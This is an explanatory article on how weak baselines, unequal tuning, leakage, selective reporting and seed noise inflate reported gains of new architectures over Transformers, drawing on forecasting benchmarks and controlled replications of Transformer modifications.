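# Why very large reported gains over Transformer baselines often come from weak baselines or evaluation errors, and how to check them

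## What an architecture comparison measures

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies to an input, in what order, and how one result feeds into the next. Training then fits the network's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data. The dominant architecture since 2017 has been the Transformer, which splits its input into pieces called tokens. In a step called attention, it computes a weight for every pair of tokens that sets how much one contributes to the other, then updates each token with the weighted mixture. A small network then processes each token separately, and the whole sequence repeats over several layers. Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so Transformers usually add information about position.

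People who propose a new architecture usually train a model that uses it, collect results for several existing models (the baselines), and show that the new model makes smaller errors on the same task. Some of the margins are very large. For forecasts 720 steps ahead, *Informer* (2020), which introduced an early Transformer for forecasting, reported a squared error 60.1% below that of a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. A percentage like that reflects the architecture and everything else that differed between the two sets of runs.

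### Fitting, choosing and testing

Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training rather than the values training fits. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the number of layers, their width, and the length of the input. Results can depend heavily on them.

To choose settings fairly, researchers divide the data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training part, compare settings on the validation part, and measure the error on the test part once, at the end. They usually choose the setting with the lowest validation loss, as *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) states. If researchers try twenty settings and report the lowest test error, they have used the test part to choose the setting, so the reported error is too optimistic an estimate of the error on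 new data.

Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing only the seed slightly changes the model's error. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) handled both the choice of settings and the effect of the seed in the usual way. They gave each search 40 trials, kept the settings with the lowest validation loss, and trained the final model with three seeds. The effect of the seed varies a lot. In one set of forecasting results in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025), the standard deviation across three seeds ranges from below 0.001 to 0.017, depending on the model and the dataset.

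### The standard forecasting test

Much of the evidence about inflated gains comes from long-term time series forecasting, where nearly all researchers run some version of the same test. The model receives the last $L$ values of one or more variables (the look-back window) and predicts the next $H$ values (the horizon). $H$ is almost always 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the common datasets. The last column below gives the longest horizon in calendar time, which varies considerably between datasets.

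| Dataset | Content | Variables | Time steps | Interval | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of electricity transformers | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 30 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, recorded more often | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 7.5 days |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 clients | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 30 days |
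| Weather | Weather indicators from Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | 5 days |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of 8 countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | 720 days |

ETT stands for Electricity Transformer Temperature, and these transformers are power-grid devices, not neural networks. The statistics table in Zeng and colleagues wrongly gives the ETTm interval as 5 minutes. Their own data description gives 15 minutes, which fits the series lengths, since ETTm's 69,680 time steps are exactly four times the 17,420 in the hourly ETTh. The same "5 min" appears in the dataset table of *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026).

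Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace this test to *Informer*, but the test has changed since then. The original horizons ran from 24 to 960 steps. The original "Weather" was hourly data from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, so two papers can both report an error on Weather but use different datasets.

*TimeKAN* (2025) follows the usual protocol. It splits each dataset chronologically into training, validation and test sets, using a 60/20/20 ratio for the ETT datasets and 70/10/20 for the others, with a look-back window of 96 steps. The look-back window is the least standardized of these settings. Most methods use 96 steps for comparison, according to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025), but *PMDformer* (2026) uses 720.

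Oil temperature and electrical load come in different units, so researchers rescale every variable to mean zero and variance one: $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the variable's mean and standard deviation (careful authors compute both on the training part alone). They then usually compute the errors on the rescaled values. With $N$ test windows and $C$ variables, the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

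$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{NCH}\sum_{n,c,h}\left(y_{n,c,h}-\hat y_{n,c,h}\right)^2,\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{NCH}\sum_{n,c,h}\left|y_{n,c,h}-\hat y_{n,c,h}\right|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat y$ the forecast. Lower is better for both.

Because the data are rescaled, always forecasting the mean would score an MSE of about 1, provided the test period resembles the period used to compute the mean. An MSE of 0.16 corresponds to a typical error of 0.4 standard deviations. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues report that repeating the last observed value scores 0.259 on Weather at horizon 96.

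MSE and MAE can rank models differently because squaring gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the same MSE as errors of 0, 0, 0 and 2, but twice the MAE. The choice of training loss therefore matters too. *TimeKAN* trains on squared error, while *STeP-TS* (2026), which uses most of the same datasets, trains on absolute error and reports both metrics.

The test windows also overlap. *Informer* slides the window forward one step at a time, so at horizon 96 two neighbouring windows share 95 of their 96 target values. Thousands of test windows therefore amount to far fewer independent tests.

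Five models come up again and again:

- Informer (2020) is a Transformer that computes full attention only for the tokens where it expects attention to matter most, which cuts the cost on long inputs, and it produces the whole horizon in one pass.
- DLinear (2022), from Zeng and colleagues, splits the look-back window into a moving average and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and adds the results.
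- PatchTST (2023) is a Transformer whose tokens are short segments of a series; it processes each variable separately with the same weights.
- iTransformer, from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *iTransformer*, makes one token out of each variable's whole look-back window, so attention runs across variables.
- TimeMixer, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TimeMixer*, has no attention and mixes the series at several time resolutions with small feed-forward networks.

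Three of the five differ mainly in what they use as a token. Text is already divided into words, but a series of measurements has "no canonical token" (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). "The Transformer baseline" in a forecasting paper can therefore be any of several quite different models.

Outside forecasting, two other scores are common. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token of a test text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

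### How the denominator sets the gain

The relative gain of a new model with error $E_{\text{new}}$ over a baseline with error $E_{\text{base}}$ is

$$G=\frac{E_{\text{base}}-E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{base}}}.$$

Suppose a new model reaches an MSE of 0.160 on Weather at horizon 96. Earlier papers repeatedly report an MSE of 0.196 for DLinear, and against that baseline the gain is 0.036/0.196, or 18.4%. Brigato and colleagues got 0.168 after tuning DLinear, which makes the gain 0.008/0.168, or 4.8%. The same model's gain is about three quarters smaller against the tuned baseline.

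The choice of baseline can change a reported gain even more. On Electricity at horizon 96, Zeng and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.140 for their linear model, 0.193 for FEDformer (a 2022 Transformer and the strongest in their table) and 0.274 for Informer. The linear model's error is 27% lower than FEDformer's and 49% lower than Informer's. A paper that quotes only the gain over the weaker baseline is accurate but misleading.

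The size of a percentage gain also depends on the metric. Taking the square root of the MSE turns the 18.4% reduction above into 9.6%, because the typical error falls from 0.443 to 0.400 standard deviations. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% is a 2% increase in right answers or a 20% cut in wrong ones. A fall in perplexity from 20 to 18 is a 10% improvement, but the corresponding log loss falls by only about 3.5%. A percentage gain therefore needs to be reported with the raw errors and the identity of the baseline.

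### What a reported gain is made of

It helps to treat the reported gain as a sum:

reported gain = real effect of the architecture + unequal tuning or training + unequal inputs or scoring + leakage + selection + chance

- The real effect is the difference that would remain if both models had the same data, inputs, training and tuning budget, averaged over many seeds.
- Unequal tuning or training means that one model had more settings tried on it, or trained for longer or with a better recipe.
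- Unequal inputs or scoring covers a longer look-back window for one model, or errors computed on different test windows.
- Leakage is any route by which test results, or information unavailable at prediction time, influence a model or the choice between models.
- Selection is the choice of which datasets, horizons and baselines to print.
- Chance is mostly the luck of the seeds.

Any of the terms can be negative. In principle, one can make the sum exact by starting from the published comparison and fixing one fault at a time. Each fix changes the gap, and these changes add up to the difference between the published gap and the clean one. The amount attributed to each fault can depend on the order of the fixes because, for example, a longer input may help only a model with the right learning rate.

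In the Weather example, the total gap in raw MSE is 0.036, and re-tuning the baseline accounts for 0.028 of it. Some of that 0.028 belongs under inputs, because the search by Brigato and colleagues could also lengthen the look-back window. The remaining 0.008 could still include the effects of leakage, selection or a lucky seed, so it can't yet be attributed to the architecture.

An architecture combines many components, and a gain may come from one that the paper's title doesn't mention. Moretti and colleagues tested one easily overlooked component, a few extra parameters specific to each series, on top of the weights that all series share. TimeMixer has such parameters and iTransformer does not. When they added them to iTransformer, its MSE on Electricity fell by nearly 10%, from 0.154 to 0.139, but its MSE on Traffic rose from 0.409 to 0.435. Removing them from TimeMixer raised its MSE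 on Electricity from 0.151 to 0.180. Any difference between TimeMixer and iTransformer in a results table therefore includes the effect of these parameters, though a reader would naturally credit the headline idea. That effect is a real part of the complete model's performance, but it isn't evidence for the headline idea.

### Why the errors tend to favour the new model

Over many papers, the unwanted terms mostly don't cancel out, because they are more likely to favor the new model than the baseline, even when nobody cheats.

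Someone developing a model trains it repeatedly, looks at the errors, and changes the design or the learning rate. Each run is a tuning trial, even if the paper doesn't count it as one. The baseline often gets only one run, at the settings its original paper recommends, or none, because its result can be copied from an earlier paper. *Informer* describes a grid search over hyperparameters but says the comparison methods were set "as recommended". An appendix gives search ranges for some of the baselines, so the imbalance may be smaller than that phrase suggests. Six years later, *PMDformer* takes the figures for five baselines from another study, while choosing learning rates in its own experiments from four values.

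Copying a baseline figure from an earlier paper saves computing time and avoids the risk of a faulty reimplementation. But the figure reflects the tuning and input length used in that paper, and later papers can keep reusing it for years. Critics of the field copy figures too. Zeng and colleagues, whose linear models outperformed the forecasting Transformers of 2022, took most of their Transformer figures from the FEDformer paper.

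Selective publication can also inflate reported gains. Saqur and colleagues argue that prestigious conferences have accepted new forecasting models largely on the basis of tiny improvements in MSE on these same datasets, and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe the result tables as unofficial leaderboards. An author has little to submit if a new model loses to a well-tuned baseline, but has a paper if it wins, for whatever reason. Even if errors helped new models and baselines equally on average, published comparisons would lean towards those where the errors helped the new model.

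## How large architecture gains are in controlled replications

Before studying a paper's experiments, a reviewer can compare a large claimed gain with the gains found in controlled replications, in which researchers give every model the same data, compute, code and training procedure. This removes most sources of inflated gains other than chance. Two large replications, five years apart, together tested about 60 changes to the Transformer. Both were on language models, but margins also shrink in forecasting when researchers repeat comparisons with better-tuned baselines.

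### More than 40 modifications in one codebase

In 2021 most Transformer users still used something close to the 2017 design, although researchers had proposed dozens of improvements. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why by rebuilding more than 40 of the proposed improvements in one codebase and training them all in nearly the same way.

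Their baseline had 223 million parameters. The team pretrained each model to fill in gaps in about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each model from scratch on English-to-German translation. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, except for using a different optimizer with two modifications, and tried to hold either the parameter count or the computation constant.

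Most modifications made no useful difference or made the model worse. SwiGLU was the best of those that left size and computation unchanged. It is a small change to the feed-forward network in which one linear transformation of the input gates another. It lowered the pretraining loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) from 1.838 to 1.789, a 4.8% reduction in perplexity. The Switch Transformer, which has many feed-forward networks and sends each token through one of them, had the lowest loss in the study, 1.758. Its perplexity was 7.7% lower than the baseline's, but it had 1.1 billion parameters, about five times as many as the baseline.

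The modifications that helped were mostly minor changes like SwiGLU, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, or changes invented in the same codebase the team used. That last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the surrounding code.

The task scores were noisier than the losses. The baseline scored 71.66 on SuperGLUE, the language-understanding test. Four models that differed from it only in their balance of depth and width had nearly the same loss but scored between 73.55 and 76.45. The baseline probably had an unlucky run, and ranking models by that score alone would have credited many modifications with gains of several points.

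Testing every modification with the same fixed settings may be unfair to one that needs its own. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that applies the same layer repeatedly and has many settings to adjust. After an eighth of the full training, its loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on the original settings, and the best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap. The changes that worked were cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger, which removed much of the repetition that distinguished the design.

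Tuning lowered the Universal Transformer's loss by about 0.135, though not enough to match the baseline. That reduction is more than twice SwiGLU's advantage at the same stage of training (0.055), so badly chosen settings could easily hide a gain as large as the best ones in this study. Narang and colleagues answered that a useful improvement should work across reasonable settings, and that if settings were the problem, theirs should have happened to suit a few of the modifications. The second argument is weaker than it looks because they took their training procedure from T5, an earlier model that their baseline closely resembles, so the settings were more likely to suit the baseline than any modification.

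### Nineteen newer modifications

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with larger models and a newer set of modifications. Its baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and already includes two of the changes that had helped in 2021, SwiGLU and a simplified normalization (rescaling of activations). The paper counts 20 modifications, but one is the baseline, which leaves 19.

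Every model trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer, learning rate and schedule, without tuning for individual methods. The main score is the average accuracy on 12 tasks, including school science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. The baseline averaged 48.29% over three seeds. The table gives each modification's difference from the baseline in percentage points. The third column gives the z-score, which is that difference divided by the noise.

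| Modification | What it changes | 1.2B: points | 1.2B: z | 3B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward network | +0.67 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each sublayer | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
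| ReLU² | Uses a squared activation function | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some attention heads suppress tokens | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another activation function | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | Adds a gate to the attention output | +0.26 | +1.2 | not run |
| Softmax-Cap | Clips extreme attention scores | +0.25 | +1.2 | not run |
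| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two methods | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| Value-Residual | Passes first-layer information to later layers | +0.17 | +0.8 | not run |
| GeGLU | Uses another activation function | +0.05 | +0.2 | not run |
| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of all earlier layers | −0.20 | −1.0 | not run |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.50 | −2.5 | not run |
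| LayerScale | Adds a learned gate to each sublayer's output | −0.91 | −4.4 | not run |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second path between layers | −2.03 | −9.8 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Applies attention to the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with input length | −6.21 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weights each token independently of the others | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

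At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, with the largest gain under one point. Seven scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, and six scored more than two below it.

### The noise floor

Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three seeds and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.21 points, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the noise floor, the spread of scores among copies of the same model. For a modification with score $x$,

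$$z=\frac{x-\bar x_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}},$$

where $\bar x_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's mean and $\sigma_{\text{base}}$ the noise floor. Softpick's first run scored 49.22%, so $z = 0.93/0.208 = 4.5$. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the estimate of it is accurate, a change with no effect lands beyond ±2 about one time in twenty.

Softmax-Cap provides a rough check on the estimate because it is effectively a fourth run of the baseline. It clips attention scores beyond ±50, which almost never occur with inputs this short. It scored 48.54%, about the same as the best of the three baseline runs.

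The floor of 0.2 points applies only to the average of all 12 tasks. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, the average moved by 0.01 points, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, rose by 2.9 points and accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, fell by 2.1. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, also reports that random initialization or data order can swing accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Much of this noise cancels in an average. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three training runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, which differed only in the last tenth of their training data. The task averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, while scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. A two-point gain on one benchmark from one run may therefore be only noise,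 but the same gain on the 12-task average would be almost ten times the noise floor.

Comparing two models at many points during training doesn't remove the effect of the random seed. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports that one version of a 123-million-parameter model led another at 30 checkpoints. Further runs showed that the seed they shared was at the favorable extreme for the first version and the unfavorable extreme for the second. Because all 30 checkpoints came from the same pair of runs, they amounted to a single comparison.

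Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the baseline's true standard deviation runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. Rare bad runs are especially easy to miss with so few seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes and found that most runs behaved alike but some were outliers. The main text of the 2026 replication lists the order of the training data among the things its seeds varied, but according to an appendix, the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor leaves out variation from data order.

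### Correcting for 19 tests

Testing 19 modifications gives noise 19 chances to look like a discovery. If none of them had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 0.62.$$

This assumes the tests are independent, but all 19 use the same baseline mean, so if the baseline's three runs came out low, every modification would look better than it is.

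Zhao and colleagues mainly used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. With 19 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, which raises the required z from about 2 to about 3. Equivalently, one can multiply each p-value by 19 and compare the product with 0.05. QK-Norm, with a z of 2.51, has a p-value of 0.012, which becomes 0.23, so it fails. HybridNorm, with a z of 3.19, passes because its p-value of 0.0014 becomes 0.027.

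After the correction, two modifications (Softpick and HybridNorm) are better than the baseline, five are worse, and the other 12 are inconclusive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a milder correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, would add QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² to the improvements and Diff-Attn to the losses.

The two gains that remain significant after correction are less certain than their p-values imply, because the z-score treats the noise as exactly known. QK-Norm and Softpick, like the baseline, had three seeds each. Pooling the runs of all three models gives a noise estimate of 0.17 points, and a t-test accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. Softpick still passes, with a corrected p-value of about 0.01, but HybridNorm, which had only one run, doesn't, at about 0.25. Without assuming that the three models are equally noisy, Zhao and colleagues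 get an uncorrected p-value of 0.0053 for Softpick, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19. The 1.2-billion-parameter results therefore contain one probable improvement, of 0.9 points. The four largest losses are far too big for the choice of test to matter.

### What happened at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues next trained 13 of the 20 configurations at 3 billion parameters, again without retuning. HybridNorm diverged, meaning that its training stopped producing valid numbers, on all three seeds they tried, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They attribute this to the normalization after the feed-forward network, where activations can grow with depth. The larger model has 28 layers and the smaller one 24. SSMax and HyperConnections also diverged, each on the one seed they tried.

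The other seven candidates all finished and beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. Two of them, QK-Norm + GeGLU and Selective + QK-Norm, had shown no detectable effect at the smaller size but came first and third at the larger size. "Most do not transfer" is therefore too strong a reading of the 1.2-billion-parameter results. With one run per method, an effect of a few tenths of a point is hard to distinguish from zero.

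However, all seven comparisons use the same single run of the baseline. If all eight models were equally good, the baseline would still come last one time in eight, and one unlucky baseline run would widen all seven margins. The smallest margin is about 4.5 times the noise floor from the smaller size, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern unless the noise is much greater at 3 billion parameters. Some of the seven gains are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain until someone trains the baseline with more seeds. The ranking of the seven methods is also unreliable, because the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods.

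### Why validation loss can mislead

Many architecture papers compare models by their loss or perplexity on held-out text, which takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than task accuracy. The results for sigmoid attention show how this comparison can go wrong. The perplexities in this table are calculated from the losses that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Model | Validation loss | Perplexity | Average task accuracy |
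|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 11.9 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 12.0 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 12.0 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 12.8 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 13.0 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 16.7 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid attention's loss is only 2.3% higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy is 16 points lower. SSMax has a slightly higher loss than sigmoid attention, but its accuracy is 10 points higher. AttnRes has a much higher loss than SSMax but the same accuracy.

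The losses still ranked sigmoid attention and SSMax as worse than the baseline. Sigmoid attention's gap of 0.058 is about five times QK-Norm's advantage of 0.012, so a careful reader would have rejected it from the losses alone. But the losses didn't show how bad the damage was. They also contained some noise, since retraining the baseline on other hardware changed its loss by 0.015, more than QK-Norm's advantage.

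Much of the damage was on LAMBADA, a task where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, which requires picking out the relevant earlier words. The baseline got 42% right, and the model with sigmoid attention got almost none. Most words in ordinary text don't depend on such a precise lookup, so a model can lose this ability with little effect on its average loss.

The formula suggests why the lookup failed. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and can give nearly all the weight to a single token. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with

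$$w=\frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}(s+b)}{n},$$

where $s$ is a token's score, $b$ a learned offset that starts at zero, and $n$ the input length, here 1,024. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so no token can receive a weight above 1/1,024, however relevant it is. The rest of the network would have to magnify the signal about a thousandfold to match what softmax can do.

In an earlier study, *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) recommend a different version of sigmoid attention, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s-\log n)$. At a score of zero this also gives a weight of about $1/n$, but a high score can raise the weight almost to 1. They warn that dividing by $n$ works poorly without a suitable offset and an extra learned gate. In one of their speech recognition experiments, adding the division raised the error rate on the harder test set from 5.2%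 to 6.6%. Their own version matched softmax in a language model with 1 billion parameters, averaging 49.5 against 49.4. The collapse in the replication may therefore be due to the variant tested, not to sigmoid attention in general. The warning about loss still holds, because one model with a reasonable loss and poor task scores is enough to support it.

The exact size of the collapse is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues say that the 11 tasks other than LAMBADA lost 3 to 8 points each. With the 42 points lost on LAMBADA, the average loss is at most 10.8 points, not 16.

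### Whether the replications were fair

Sigmoid attention wasn't the only method to change on its way into the replication. Softpick, the one probable improvement, did too. Zhao and colleagues computed ordinary softmax weights, subtracted $1/n$ from each and set the negative results to zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the function as

$$\mathrm{Softpick}(x)_i=\frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\,0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|},$$

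which behaves differently, because the scores that it sets to zero still count in the denominator. They found their function about level with softmax at 340 million parameters but 2.5 to 6 points worse on four accuracy tests at 1.8 billion, with the same settings for both. So the replication's best result supports a relative of the published method, and the published method did badly at a similar size in its inventors' own tests.

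The replication also uses a reduced version of HyperConnections, with two paths and no learned mixing of paths at each layer's input. Zhao and colleagues say the original gains came from a model with 671 billion parameters, but *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports an improvement at 7 billion, from 70.1 to 71.0 on a task average. HybridNorm's failure may come from the training settings, since *HybridNorm* (2025) reports stable training and lower loss than the usual normalization, both at 1.2 billion parameters over a trillion tokens and in a larger model that activates only some of its parameters for each token.

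A shared training recipe can also put a method at a disadvantage, even when the code is faithful. LayerScale starts with each sublayer contributing almost nothing, so it may need a different learning rate or longer training to catch up. Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method would bring back the inequality they wanted to remove. That defense is fair if the aim is to find changes that people can drop into an existing model. But measuring how good a method can be would require an equal tuning budget for every model, including the baseline. Neither study can rule out gains that appear only at larger scale.

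These objections make the individual verdicts uncertain, especially the negative ones. They give much less support to a claim of a very large gain, because a faithful implementation with good settings would have to turn an effect near or below zero into one many times larger than any that either team measured. In the 2021 study, the best change at equal size and computation lowered perplexity by 4.8%. In the 2026 study, the better of the two leading methods in the loss table lowered perplexity by 1.2%, and the best task gain was 0.9 points at the smaller size and 1.7 at the larger. The published gain for hyper-connections at 7 billion parameters is similar, at 0.9 points. A paper that reports 30% lower perplexity at equal computation is claiming a reduction about six times the largest of these.

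### From plausibility to probability

Bayes' rule turns this background into a rough probability. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5% of new architectures really do have a large advantage over a well-tuned Transformer. Suppose also that a paper reports a large gain 80% of the time when the advantage is real, and 10% of the time when it isn't, because of weak baselines, errors or luck. The probability that a reported large gain is real is then

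$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{large reported gain})=\frac{0.05\times0.80}{0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.10}=\frac{0.040}{0.135}\approx 0.30.$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new architectures, 50 have a real advantage, and papers report a large gain for 40 of those. Papers also report a large gain for 95 of the other 950. Most of the reported large gains (95 of 135) are therefore false, even though only 10% of the architectures without a real advantage had one reported.

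The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With a prior of 2% it falls to 14%, and with a prior of 20% it rises to 67%. A reviewer can do little about the prior, but can reduce the 10% rate of false large gains by checking the comparison. If the paper's controls cut that rate to 1%, the same 5% prior would give a probability of about 81%.

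## Whether a simple model or a stripped-down version does as well

A reviewer can score a trivial forecast on the same test data, fit a simple linear model, and retrain the new model without the component credited with the gain. These experiments take little effort compared with developing a new architecture. If the simple model or the stripped-down version does about as well as the full model, that component can't be the reason for the gain.

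### Trivial forecasts

Persistence repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. If $x_t$ is the latest value, the forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\hat y_{t+h}=x_t$. Seasonal repetition copies the latest full cycle instead. For a cycle of $m$ steps,

$$\hat y_{t+h}=x_{t+h-m\lceil h/m\rceil}.$$

With hourly data and $m=24$, the forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow is the value at 3 p.m. today. With $m=168$, it is the value at the same hour a week earlier. Neither method has parameters to fit.

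The right simple baseline depends on the series. On Electricity at horizon 96, Zeng and colleagues report an MSE of 1.588 for persistence, while always forecasting the mean scores about 1. For a series with a stable mean and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of persistence is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho_h)$, where $\rho_h$ is the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. Persistence therefore does worse than the mean whenever that correlation is below 0.5, and electricity use at midnight is a poor predictor of electricity use at noon. Beating persistence on Electricity shows almost nothing about a model's skill, so a paper that uses this dataset should include seasonal repetition as a baseline.

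Persistence is much harder to beat on Weather. It scored 0.259 at horizon 96, better than Autoformer (a 2021 forecasting Transformer) at 0.266 and Informer at 0.300. On mean absolute error, it beat all five Transformers in the comparison at every horizon, although those models don't minimize absolute error in training.

### Why the Exchange results mislead

On the Exchange dataset, a model can beat Transformers by a wide margin and still forecast nothing useful. Zeng and colleagues report these MSEs.

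| Horizon | Persistence | DLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 1.204 |
| 336 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.460 | 0.509 | 1.672 |
| 720 | 0.823 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 1.447 | 2.478 |

For exchange rates at horizon 96, DLinear's error is 45% lower than that of FEDformer, the best Transformer. But it is no lower than the error from repeating the last known rate (persistence), a forecast that is of no use to a currency trader.

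The blog post *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024) explains why. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable step. Earlier values then add no information, so persistence is the best possible forecast under squared error. If each step has variance $s^2$, the expected squared error $h$ steps ahead is $hs^2$, and the average over the horizon is $s^2(H+1)/2$, so the score should grow almost in proportion to the horizon. Starting from 0.081 at horizon 96, the formula gives 0.161, 0.281 and 0.602 at the longer horizons. The first two are close to the actual scores. The third is too low, but the actual score at that horizon is not very reliable, because the test period of about 1,500 days fits only two non-overlapping 720-day windows.

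DLinear's 22% advantage over persistence at horizon 720 isn't reliable either. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) later reported 0.929 for DLinear at that horizon, which is worse than persistence.

Another test by Zeng and colleagues helps explain why the Transformers did worse than persistence. They randomly shuffled the values in the look-back window. On Exchange at horizon 96, the error of a linear model rose from 0.080 to 0.133, but FEDformer's barely changed, from 0.161 to 0.160. A model that ignores the order of its inputs can't pick out the latest value, which on a random walk is the only one that helps predict future values.

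According to the post, the iTransformer and Autoformer papers are among those that omit the persistence baseline. The post also points out that an average over the horizon can hide a lack of skill, since a model may forecast the first few steps well and the rest no better than chance. Plotting the errors of the model and the trivial forecast at each step would reveal this.

### How DLinear works

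Before 2022, the non-Transformer baselines in long-term forecasting papers predicted one step, fed that prediction back in as an input, and repeated the process, so their errors accumulated. Informer and its successors predicted the whole horizon at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference, rather than attention, explained most of the reported gains. To test the idea, they built very simple models that also predict the whole horizon at once. The best known, DLinear, works like this:

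1. Take the last $L$ values of one variable, $x$.
2. Average them over a sliding window of 25 steps, padding the ends to keep the length. The result is the trend, $x_{\text{trend}}$.
3. Subtract the trend from $x$ to get the remainder.
4. Multiply the trend and the remainder by separate weight matrices, each with $H$ rows and $L$ columns, and add the results.

$$\hat y = W_s\,(x-x_{\text{trend}})+W_t\,x_{\text{trend}}+b$$

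Every forecast value is a weighted sum of past values plus a constant. All variables share the same weights, and the model never uses one variable to forecast another. With $L=96$ and $H=720$, it has about 140,000 parameters, compared with 20.7 million for FEDformer.

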